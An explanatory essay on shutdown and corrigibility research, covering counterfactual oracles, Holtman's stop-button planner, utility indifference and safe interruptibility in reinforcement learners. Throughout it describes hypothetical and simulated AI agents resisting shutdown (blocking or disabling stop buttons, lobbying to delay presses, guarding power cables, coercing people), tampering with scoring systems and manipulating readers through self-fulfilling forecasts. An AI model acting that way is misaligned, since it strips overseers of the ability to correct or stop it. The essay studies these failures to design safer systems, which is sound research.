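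The incentive is more dangerous when the oracle can choose between several futures. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a contributor recalls Armstrong's example of an oracle that predicts a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. Suppose the price would otherwise have averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The best honest forecast would have an average squared error of 100, whereas the prediction of zero would have no error.

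### Scoring only the unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when its answer stays hidden. The oracle writes an answer *o* to a question about some quantity *F*, such as the number of cases. A random device then triggers an erasure with a small, fixed probability. If the erasure happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and gives the oracle a score S(*F*, *o*). If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

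The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(erasure) × E[S(*F*, *o*) | erasure] + P(no erasure) × 0.

The second term stays at zero whatever readers do with the answer, and the oracle can't change the probability of erasure, so its best answer is the one with the highest expected score given erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, under which the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. Since an answer that nobody reads can't affect *F*, the oracle does best by reporting E[*F* | erasure], the expected value of *F* when the answer stays hidden.

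| Forecast | Cases if unread | Error if unread | Cases if published | Error if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 800 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 0 |

Only the error on unread forecasts affects the counterfactual oracle's score, so it answers 1,200. If the officials publish that, 600 cases follow.

The oracle can answer this way even if it knows that people read 99 of every 100 answers and that publishing this one will halve the number of cases. It only acts as if nobody will read the answer, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people do. This is called effective disbelief. A fixed reward works here, though not for the shutdown button, because a random device sets the chance of erasure. The device also prevents the oracle from managing the news, since a random erasure carries no information about infections.

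Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people did see it, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from predictions nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

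### Why the assumption does so little harm here

This oracle is the best example for anyone who thinks that planning on a false assumption can be harmless. Its assumption that nobody will read the answer is true on every occasion that affects its score, and people can use those occasions to check how well it predicts.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains why the check is informative. He interprets the scheme as supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers supplied from outside. Training continues for as long as people use the oracle, and an erasure means that the current question was randomly selected as a training example. He quotes Paul Christiano, who stresses in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the selection happens after the system has answered. If the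 oracle can't predict which answers will count, it can't do well on those and badly on the rest.

People who read the oracle's answer need to know that it assumes nobody will read it. Officials who know this can treat 1,200 as the number of cases to expect if nobody responds to the forecast, and decide how much to do. Someone who mistook 1,200 for a prediction of the actual number would be wrong by 600.

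Holtman argues that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want warnings that become self-negating prophecies. The infection forecast is one example, but not every forecast would negate itself. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely an influential market oracle's predictions are to be self-negating rather than self-fulfilling. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a prediction of a high profit raised the profit further.

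### Questions whose answer depends on being read

Sometimes people need to know what will happen after they have read the answer. *Predicting perverse donors* observes that people expect similar outcomes with and without a prediction because they assume the prediction won't change behaviour much. If it does change behaviour much, the counterfactual oracle's answer may be a poor guide to what follows. Armstrong (2019) acknowledges in *Contest* that the answer is about a world its readers don't live in.

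Asking again can help. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to run a new oracle as soon as the last one has shut down. Once the officials have published 1,200, they could ask a new oracle how many cases to expect now, and it would answer 600. That answer is correct as long as they don't publish it. If they did publish it, and people relaxed their precautions to match, there would be 900 cases.

For other questions, people have to decide in advance what they will do if the answer is erased. An oracle has no useful basis for saying whether a medical treatment works unless someone will test it when the answer stays hidden. In Armstrong's example, funders are choosing among many research teams. They commit to picking two teams at random if they don't see the answer, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently.

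Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* he reports that the best ones for this design asked the oracle to predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize in this category, and one of his entries asked for the best posts that would appear on an AI research forum in some future period. This suits the design because a sound argument is still sound when people read it early.

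Even for questions like these, the oracle learns only from outcomes that someone survives to record. Another entry in the contest proposed predicting future news articles to get warning of disasters. It came with the caveat that the oracle could not predict a disaster severe enough to disable its own scoring system. The absence of a warning might therefore give people a false sense of security.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. People read its answer before the outcome determines its score, so it can predict what will actually happen. It still favours predictions that confirm themselves, so given a choice of 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 cases, it would pick 800.

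### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer is not enough if people then read another's. Suppose that whenever an erasure hides the infection forecast, officials put the same question to a backup oracle, which also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure. The backup answers 1,200. The original oracle can predict that after its own answer is erased, there will be 600 cases if people read the backup's forecast and 1,200 if they don't. Its best answer is therefore 0.99 × 600 + 0.01 × 1,200 = 606. When officials publish this forecast, people take few precautions and there are 897 cases.

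Armstrong and O'Rourke propose not asking the same question again after an erasure. In one of his sample contest entries, Armstrong has the programmers wait a month before putting the question to any oracle. But this restricts only people who have agreed to it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post describes several groups that build counterfactual oracles independently, each with its own random device. When one group's answer stays hidden, the public can still read the others', so the oracles learn from one another's influence and may make manipulative predictions.

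The infection example shows how the safety of one oracle depends on how other people run theirs. Suppose two agencies each run a counterfactual oracle, each independently erases one forecast in a hundred at random, and people respond to the average of the forecasts they see. When one forecast is erased, people still see the other 99% of the time, so each oracle does best to predict 1,200 minus 0.495 times the other's forecast. Both settle at about 803. When people read both forecasts, there are about 799 cases, which is almost exactly the self-confirming prediction the design was meant to avoid. If the agencies used the same random draw, both forecasts would be erased together and both oracles would answer 1,200.

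A contributor to the contest raised the possibility that an oracle could relay a message from a future hostile AI. Suppose an oracle predicts a message that people will write next week if its answer stays hidden, and a hostile AI would take over during that week. The most accurate prediction is then whatever the hostile AI would write, and reading it might help that AI come to power. A chain of oracles, each predicting the next one's output, could relay such a message from much further in the future. As a partial remedy, participants in the discussion proposed that after an erasure, people stop using oracles for the period the hidden forecast covers. This breaks the chain, but a single oracle could still relay a message from within the period it forecasts.

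### Few scores, and a scoring system worth attacking

If each answer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, an oracle gets feedback on about ten of every 1,000 answers. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the concern that learning would be very slow, and that the zero rewards in between could teach the oracle the wrong thing. Others reply that designers can skip the learning step whenever people read the answer, and can train the oracle on past data before anyone relies on it. Designers could also make erasures more frequent, but at one in ten, people would lose a tenth of their answers. Holtman's version avoids that loss because erasures happen only in an edited planning model, but that leaves no real unread answers to check the assumption against.

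The proof also requires that the oracle cannot influence the random device. If the score is minus the squared error, an erased answer never scores above zero, so an oracle that could influence the device would gain by making erasures rarer. If the designers added a large bonus to every score, it would gain by making erasures more common. In either case, the oracle would again have an incentive to affect whether people read its answer.

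Tampering with the scoring system could be worth even more. A critic in the same discussion suggests that an oracle predicting share prices might do best with an answer that alters the tracking system so that it always matches the answer. People couldn't catch this by reading the answer, because under this design they aren't allowed to see it. Wei Dai originally thought designers could rule this out by taking the correct answer from a source the oracle can't influence and using a very simple program to measure how far the oracle's answer is from it. Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is still a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that the designers would be running a system that looks for ways around their defences.

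Wei Dai later added a note saying he had changed his mind. Participants in the discussion under his post concluded that designers would need a system that minimises its real error while pretending it has no influence over the correct answer, even if it could break out and change that answer. One commenter calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Erasure ensures that no reader will respond to the answer, but the oracle may still be able to affect the outcome in other ways. If it is capable enough to break out, the safety of the design again depends on its acting on an assumption it knows to be false.

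The proof also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that also optimized later scores might manipulate readers to make future questions easier. Commenters disagree about whether training would produce such an oracle. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts a system to reduce its error on the current example, which should discourage it from giving up accuracy now for a later advantage. But a system with longer-term aims could still emerge if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find. For reasons like these, Wei Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs both safe and useful.

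### From an oracle to an agent

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. The paper suggests that the same solution should work for incentive problems in many other contexts.

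A shutdown-neutral agent that plans as if nobody will press the button seems to be one of these. Its designers score it on what happens if nobody presses the button, just as the oracle's designers score the oracle on what happens if nobody reads its answer. Neither system gains from influencing what happens if someone does. Both also ignore the harm that can follow in that case. The oracle doesn't consider whether a forecast of 1,200 will cause a panic, and the agent doesn't consider whether stopping halfway will ruin the job.

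Unlike the agent, the oracle has already shut down by the time anyone reads its answer, so people decide what to do about it. If asked for the best plan on the condition that nobody presses the button, an oracle would answer Leave in the running example. Operators who know that they press the button three times in ten could then add a safe stopping point, raising the expected value from 70 to 81. An agent that plans on the same condition carries out Leave without giving anyone that opportunity, and if someone presses the button, the job is worth nothing. The oracle's assumption does less harm than the agent's because readers can allow for it, even though it is false 99 times in 100 and the agent's is false only 30 times in 100.

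Operators could restore most of this protection by reviewing every plan before the agent acts on it. The agent would then be close to an oracle, and it could work only as fast as people could understand its plans.

The agent's assumption is also harder to check than the oracle's. Erased answers are a random sample of all the oracle's answers, so they fairly represent its ability. But operators press a shutdown button because of what they see, so they stop most of the faulty runs, as in the earlier example. Someone who judged the agent on the remaining runs would think it much more reliable than it was. Scoring the agent only when a random device has jammed the button would make the sample fair, but the agent would still not have prepared for a real press.

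## The planner that uses a model in which the stop button does nothing

In Holtman's counterfactual planning, the agent's learned model stays accurate and only the planning world contains the false assumption. In his stop-button design, the button has no effect on the agent in the planning world but works normally in the real one.

### What the agent learns and what the designer writes

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The first shows the learning world, which is normally the real world. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a function S gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent has no direct access to S, but it records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. A machine-learning system uses this record to build a prediction function L, which should approximate S.

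The second diagram shows the planning world, which starts from the present state. L predicts what each action would lead to, and a reward function R scores each step. The agent looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward, and it can repeat this calculation at every time step.

For the stop button, the designer adds a mode to the learning world, which can be either "go" or "stop".

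| Part | Who or what supplies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | The real world, through sensors | Includes the button, the people near it and the agent's machinery |
| Prediction function L | Machine learning | Predicts the next state, including whether someone presses the button |
| Reward function R | The designer | Scores each step |
| Mode | The designer | Changes from "go" to "stop" after a press and never changes back |
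| Action rule | The designer | Performs the planner's best action in "go" mode and does nothing in "stop" mode |
| Planning world | The designer, with L inside it | Lets the planner keep acting, because it has no mode |

Once the stop button is pressed, the action rule makes the agent do nothing at every later step, regardless of the planner's output. A more advanced version could run a prepared shutdown routine instead. Holtman also has the mode change to "stop" after a fixed number of steps, in case the people who should press the button no longer can. The mode also changes if the agent's expected total reward exceeds a ceiling, which would suggest that the agent was becoming too powerful.

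The designer can make the planning world false without altering L. L still predicts presses, and people in the planning world still push the button. The planner keeps acting because the button in that world doesn't affect its ability to act. This planning world would be accurate for an agent that had no stop button.

The agent can therefore know all about its button. In Holtman's design this knowledge makes no difference, provided that L is accurate. The mismatch between the two worlds is part of the agent's specification, so more learning would not correct it. If the designers had tried to hide the button instead, a curious agent would probably find it eventually, and their safety would then depend on whether the agent cared about it.

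The design works only if the button stops the agent through the mode alone. If a press also cut the power to the agent's motors, L would learn to predict the power cut, and the planner would have a reason to prevent it.

### Leave, Block and Prepare in the planning world

In the running example, operators in the planning world press the button three times in ten if the agent leaves it alone, just as they do in the real world. But the job carries on after a press, so Leave is worth 100, Block 95 and Prepare 90. The planner picks Leave, as the agent with utility indifference did. It doesn't tamper with the button, but in the real world it does 11 points worse on average than it would with Prepare.

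The two agents make the same choice here but differ on some others. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, the planner expects button presses at their true rate and assumes only that they will not stop it. In its model, the other party to the 1,000-point bet still collects after a press, so the planner values the bet at −299.3 and refuses it.

The planner also has no reason to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. In its model the coin lands tails half the time, and the planner counts those cases whether or not the arm presses the button. For the same reason, it correctly estimates the rate of faults in its work.

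The planner overlooks any loss caused by its own stopping, such as data left unreadable by a half-finished database migration, because in the model it uses for planning, it never stops halfway.

The planner's better judgement about bets also weakens its neutrality. Once it holds the sensible bet, which gains 1 point without a press and loses 2 with one, it would give up as much as 0.87 points to cut the chance of a press from 30 to 1 per cent, as we would expect from the impossibility proof. The planner ignores what a press does to the agent, but it can still have a reason to influence the button when something else, such as a bet, depends on a press.

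### Direct and indirect incentives

Holtman claims to remove only the direct incentive to prevent a press, which is the extra reward an agent earns by continuing to run. Something else in the planning world, such as the bet, can still give the agent an indirect incentive to control the button.

Holtman's main example is coercion. An agent that earns reward for making paperclips might consider threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in the planning world resemble real people, so they expect the button to work and may reach for it when the agent threatens them. The threat is more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks their way to the button. If the planner predicts that people would always get there first, it has no reason to try to block them. If the agent has a good chance of getting there first, seizing the button may be the first step of its best plan. The agent might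 still stop before taking that step because the plan's expected reward exceeds the ceiling, but Holtman counts this as the lucky case.

The planner must also predict what people will do when they press the button and nothing happens. Holtman reports simulations of a related agent, whose operators can replace its reward function through a terminal. In that agent's planning world, the terminal doesn't work and people end up physically attacking the agent, so the agent expects an attack and has a reason to defend itself.

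Suppose that half the operators who press the button to no effect then pull out the power cable, which ruins the job. Leave is then worth 85 in the planning world, because the job fails in 15 cases out of 100. If guarding the cable always works and lowers the job's value by 5 points, guarding is worth 95, so the agent guards the cable. Real operators would rarely need to pull the cable, because their button works. But if the button ever failed, they couldn't pull the cable either, because the agent would be guarding it.

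The agent might also damage the button to get its metal, which it could use to make paperclips even if its planning gives no value to the button as a control. Holtman suggests placing such equipment far from the agent's factory and supplying scrap metal closer.

The computer that runs the stop rule also needs protection. If the reward depends on a signal from a sensor that counts paperclips, the agent could try to alter its own computer to raise the signal, and might destroy the stop rule in the process. Holtman proposes capping the reward and surrounding the computer with alarms that trigger a penalty. A penalty of 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering would deter it even from a plan with a 99 per cent chance of evading the alarms, because the remaining 1 per cent carries an expected loss of twice that gain.

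He also proposes a decoy button that is less well guarded than the computer and gives a larger reward than tampering could. An agent that found a way past the alarms would press the decoy first, which would stop the agent. Because the planner assumes nothing can stop it, it would have no reason to disable the trap before pressing the button.

Subagents are a harder problem. An agent that builds a helper to earn more reward has no reason to give the helper a stop button. The ceiling on expected reward might stop the main agent in time, but it wouldn't stop a helper that was already running. Holtman says the general problem of stopping subagents is unsolved. He doesn't think any design can reduce the remaining risks to zero, and he recommends several independent safeguards.

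### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested an earlier design in a simulated car factory. When people pressed the button, this agent received a compensating term equal to what it could still have earned without the press minus what it expected to earn after the press. It had no separate planning world. The results are still relevant to the planner because Holtman reports that a later agent with a compensating term behaves exactly like his counterfactual planner with a terminal.

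In each time step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars or do nothing. It can also build 9 petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. Electric cars are always worth 1 point each, but petrol cars are worth 2 points before the press and −2 after it. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent doesn't have to learn anything, because it can predict the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulation.

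Holtman varied how far one act of lobbying moves the button press, from zero to five time steps. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. If each act delayed the press by at least one and a half steps, the agent put it off for all 25 steps of the run. With compensation, the agent never lobbied at any of the five values he reports, which range from 0.2 to 5 steps per act. It built petrol cars until people pressed the button after the sixth step, and then switched to electric cars.

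Holtman also tried the formula that Soares and colleagues had analysed. It uses the agent's expected score given that the button is not pressed, but this agent sometimes knew that the button would be pressed, which left that score undefined. When Holtman set it to zero, the agent lobbied.

Another test offered a gamble together with an arm that would press the button after a loss. The agent using the formula from Soares and colleagues took the gamble at every chance of winning Holtman tried, from 30 to 70 per cent. Holtman's agent refused it below 50 per cent, was indifferent at 50 and accepted it above that. Compensation based on the agent's actual situation had removed the incentive to manage the news. But building the arm carried no penalty in this test, so the agent still arranged for the button to be pressed if it lost a gamble it had chosen to take.

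A further test shows how small a gain might lead an agent like this to tamper with its stop button. If disabling the button reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, the agent left it alone. If disabling or pressing it increased production by 1 per cent, the agent did so. Holtman therefore wants tampering to require a lot of resources. In one of his designs, the agent needs a steady stream of signed permission messages from a remote centre and treats their absence as a press of the button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

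The agent prepared badly for the button press even though it could predict exactly when the press would come. At the sixth step, it stopped production to install a petrol-car upgrade that it would never use. It turned down an upgrade that would have doubled its output of electric cars, the only cars it would build after the press. It also refused to give up one car to prevent a later breakdown that would end its electric car production.

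Holtman corrected the last of these failures with a penalty of 10,000 points. The penalty applies whenever a hypothetical agent that cared only about what happens after the button press could no longer achieve a minimum score. Because the compensation includes the same penalty, the actual agent gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car and prevented the breakdown.

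A similar penalty could solve the problem with Prepare. If the minimum shutdown score is 50, Leave and Block fail with scores of 0 and −5, and Prepare passes with 60, so the agent would prepare. The same fix seems possible for the counterfactual planner if the designer adds the penalty to its reward function. But the penalty does not depend on how likely a press is. Preparing is worthwhile in this example only if the chance of a press is above one in seven. If the chance were 1 per cent, the agent would still prepare and would lose 9.3 points on average.

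The penalty also helped with some subagents. When the agent could build a second petrol line that either obeyed or ignored stop signals, at the same price, compensation alone left it indifferent. With the penalty, it built the line that obeyed. But it would still have no reason to avoid an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the score after a press counts finished cars, not engines. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation, so that it cared a little about what followed a press. It built the line that obeyed stop signals but began lobbying to delay the press.

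The agent also would not create a successor whose reward function led to materially different choices. Holtman proves that this protects the shutdown part of the reward function as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed. But the agent would give up its compensation for enough extra petrol cars. It refused 4 but accepted 6, and its successor then lobbied. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

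The compensating term created one new problem. It subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown goal could earn, so the agent can increase its compensation by building a device that would sabotage such an agent. When Holtman made this possible, the agent built the device and lobbied for the stop button to be pressed earlier. He removed the incentive with a more complicated formula. The counterfactual planner avoids this problem because it has no compensating term.

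### Is this just giving a press zero probability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, criticised schemes of this kind in an online exchange with Holtman. He said that some versions of utility indifference had turned out to be equivalent to assigning zero probability to the button being pressed. An agent that assumes the button will never be pressed has no use for it and will tend to leave it out when it redesigns itself. He also doubted that the scheme would keep working as the agent became more capable. He expected that a weak AI trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would start acting as if the answer were 4 once it became much more intelligent.

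Holtman replied that he was deliberately breaking one principle of coherence, that an agent should plan with an accurate model of its own computer. He considered this much less dangerous than getting arithmetic wrong. Coherence theorems describe how an agent must behave if it satisfies certain axioms, but designers don't have to build agents that satisfy them. He pointed out that people and most existing AI systems violate some of these axioms.

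He also argued that whether an agent looks coherent depends on the goal one has in mind. A program trained to lose at poker will seem irrational to anyone who assumes it was trained to win. Holtman said that people who expect a sufficiently intelligent stop-button planner to remove its button, because the button limits its reward, similarly confuse the agent in the planning world with the one in the real world, since only the first maximises R. The real agent is perfectly rational if its reward function is defined to give it a point whenever it follows its program.

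This last argument proves little, because it would also show that a badly broken agent is rational. It does show that coherence alone cannot settle whether the planner is a good design. Operators care about real-world results, and this planner gets worse ones than it would if it prepared for the stop button to be pressed.

Yudkowsky's description is partly right. The planner gives presses their true probability, which is why it rejects the losing bet and has no use for the arm, but it gives zero probability to a press stopping it. When it chooses between Leave, Block and Prepare, this has the same effect as assuming that the button will never be pressed. Holtman also accepts that the planner is indifferent to what happens to its stop button. If removing the button brought even a slight benefit, the planner would remove it, so Yudkowsky is right that the button needs some other protection.

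His comparison with arithmetic is less convincing for this design. Nobody trains L to make false predictions, and making L more accurate does not change the planning world the designer wrote around it. The comparison fits better if one system learns both to predict the world and to choose actions, because the designer may then have no separate place to put the false assumption.

Holtman suggests training such a system in a simulation where the button does nothing, then turning off its learning before it is used. He says many current systems tolerate being switched off for much the same reason, but he finds this unsatisfactory for more advanced ones. An agent that kept learning, or could work out its situation by reasoning, might discover that the button does stop it. It is unclear whether an agent would keep planning with a model it knew to be false.

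### When the button reappears in the learned model

A reader of Holtman's work raised a different problem. An advanced AI builds its own model of the world and keeps revising it. Even if designers could find and delete the part that represents being turned off, the AI might work out that possibility again. It might also represent the possibility in four unconnected ways, and the designers would have to find them all.

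Holtman answers that he does not need to find or delete anything inside the learned model, L, because the designer writes the outer structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the planner can always act. L only predicts how the environment changes from one state to the next, so how it represents the button does not affect the planner's ability to act.

This deals with the button, but L might also represent the agent's own computer, including its stop rule. In a badly learned model, the agent's motors might then follow this simulated computer instead of the action the planner is considering. If they always did, every action would seem to have the same result, and Holtman says the agent would freeze. If they did half the time, the planner would predict that a press would interrupt some of its work, and it would have an incentive to prevent the press.

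As a rough illustration, suppose the planner gives half its weight to a world where the button works and half to one where it does nothing. Leave is then worth 85, Block 94.5 and Prepare 85.5, so the agent blocks the button. It prefers Block to Leave once the weight on the working button exceeds about 17 per cent. The blocking that the design was meant to prevent can therefore return if even a fairly small part of the agent's real-world belief that the button works enters its planning.

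Holtman argues that a good learning system is unlikely to make this mistake. An accurate L has to predict the effect of every possible action in every state, and a model in which the motors don't respond to the planner's action cannot do that. He admits that the record alone may not rule out such a model, because it contains only actions that the agent's computer actually chose. He therefore also relies on a preference for simpler models and on random actions, which help the system learn that the motors respond to whatever command they receive.

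The stop button makes this harder to learn. The real agent does nothing after a press, so its record contains no examples of it acting then, and the stop rule prevents random actions too. But the planner's model has to predict what the agent's actions would do after a press. A learning system could conclude that the agent's commands have no effect once someone has pressed the button, since this is consistent with every observation. The planner would then have a direct incentive to prevent a press.

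Holtman notes a similar difficulty for his version of the counterfactual oracle, whose record never includes people's responses to a blank screen. For the stop button, designers could supply the missing data from earlier training runs or simulations in which someone presses the button and the agent carries on working. Holtman allows the agent's record to begin with data of this kind. But designers would have to include enough examples for L to predict well in a situation that the working agent never experiences because of the stop rule.

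## The reinforcement learner that learns as if it is never interrupted

Holtman's designer deliberately writes the false assumption into the planning world. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that long predates this debate, has a similar assumption built in, though nobody intended it.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. The main results on how such agents respond to interruptions date from 2016 to 2021. They concern small agents in simple environments, and developers train today's language-model agents with other algorithms.

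### Two ways to value the next step

The agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. An estimate is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then carries on. After each step, the agent updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. Q-learning and the Sarsa algorithm both use this rule but value the next situation differently. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually performs next, even if an interruption forced it.

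Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10, but operators stop it in a corridor on half of those trips, which leaves it with 0. A long route has a reward of 7 and no interruptions. The robot can also disable the interruption, which reduces its reward by 1, and then take the short route for a total of 9. For simplicity, γ is 1.

In the corridor, the robot can keep going or stand still. An interruption forces it to stand still, so both algorithms learn that standing still is worth 0. Their estimate for keeping going stays at 10. To calculate the value of entering the corridor, Q-learning uses the higher of these two estimates, so it arrives at 10 however often the operators stop the robot. Sarsa uses 0 after an interruption and 10 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single interruption would lower an estimate of 10 to 9, and over many trips the estimate averages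 about 5.

| Option | Q-learning's estimate | Sarsa's estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Long route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Disable the interruption, then short route | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot trained with Q-learning takes the short route and does not disable the interruption. The robot trained with Sarsa disables it if it can, and otherwise takes the long route.

The Q-learner's belief that no interruption will come is again an as-if belief. Holtman's planner has an accurate estimate of how often people press the button, but the Q-learner's table contains no such estimate. In the running example, a Q-learner whose button overrides its actions would pick Leave, as Holtman's planner does, while Sarsa would learn the true averages and pick Block.

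If interruptions continue after training, the Q-learner's neutrality lowers its reward. It earns 5 per trip when the long route would have earned 7, and more experience doesn't correct the mistake. The long route is better whenever operators stop the robot on more than three trips in ten. But if the interruptions end with training, the assumption that the robot is never interrupted becomes true. The Q-learner then earns 10 per trip, while a robot that has learned to take the long route earns 7.

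### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose interruptions should not affect what it learns. The robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers want it to fetch boxes. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience is also likely to bias what it learns.

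Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. A signal from an operator switches the agent from its base policy, which is its ordinary way of choosing actions, to an interruption policy, such as standing still. Designers can add such a switch to any agent, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that doing so may change what the agent learns.

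An agent is safely interruptible if, even after repeated interruptions, it learns to "act as if it would never be interrupted again". To make this precise, Orseau and Armstrong suppose, at each point in the interrupted agent's history, that there are no further interruptions. They then compare the reward its base policy would collect from there with the most any policy could collect. The agent is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent does during them.

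They prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. Their counterexample for Sarsa resembles the two routes. One way of acting is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when interruptions occur at least half the time. A way of avoiding interruptions is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid them. With a small change, Sarsa meets the definition too. The changed version updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own base policy, even when an interruption forces a different action.

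The proofs for both algorithms require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation. An agent that operators always stopped in the corridor would never learn what lay beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail at random, with a failure rate that falls towards zero. One schedule that satisfies their proof has a failure rate of up to 1/log *t* after *t* steps, which is still about 7 per cent after a million steps. Designers can multiply that rate by a small constant, but the stop button would still sometimes fail.

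Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They prove that, with two modifications, it too is safely interruptible, but only on average over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It shows that great learning ability does not by itself produce resistance. But the result depends on the designers choosing how the agent explores and plans, so it is little evidence about an agent that can revise those choices.

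Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the problem as the part of corrigibility that appears in machine learning: an agent must not learn to avoid interruptions after people have interrupted it. This is narrower than neutrality about shutdown, because an agent that has never been interrupted could still work out from a manual that it has a stop button and that disabling the button would help it finish its job.

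Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a button for cases where it is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's definition still applies if the reward function is wrong, but the agent will then return to the wrong task whenever people release the button.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, which they think may need "a completely different solution". Operators who stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night want it to accept being stopped and to leave its work in good order beforehand. A safely interruptible agent neglects Prepare, just as agents with utility indifference and counterfactual planning do.

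### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network agents in small grid environments. In one environment, an agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. Its path runs through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to step on a button that disables the interruption.

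Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the agent's behaviour to make actions more likely when they have led to high reward.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded. When the interruption replaced a step to the left with a step up, Leike and colleagues had to make sure that Rainbow recorded the step up. If the delivery robot instead recorded "keep going" whenever it chose that action, even when operators had stopped it, keeping going would appear to be worth 5. Q-learning would then value the short route at 5 too, and the robot would disable the interruption.

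They scored safety by counting reward only in episodes without an interruption, and warned that training an agent on this measure could introduce a bias. Utility indifference relies on a similar measure, which is why it leads an agent to manage the news.

Another environment shows the drawback of ignoring changes to one's own actions. An agent can walk straight to gold worth 50 points, or stop on the way to drink whisky for 5 points. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it would take the best actions afterwards, which meant walking straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky.

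They also switched off a common enhancement to Rainbow that credits an action with the rewards received over several steps. When the enhancement was set to three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. It would probably also make an agent more sensitive to interruptions, since the rewards that follow a forced action would count towards the choice that led to it. A change made only to speed up learning could therefore remove the agent's neutrality.

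### What the learning rule optimises

Leike and colleagues explained the difference between their agents by whether the learning algorithm was off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one way of acting while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns about the way it is currently acting. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the exact quantity it optimises, and that the off-policy/on-policy distinction does not predict it.

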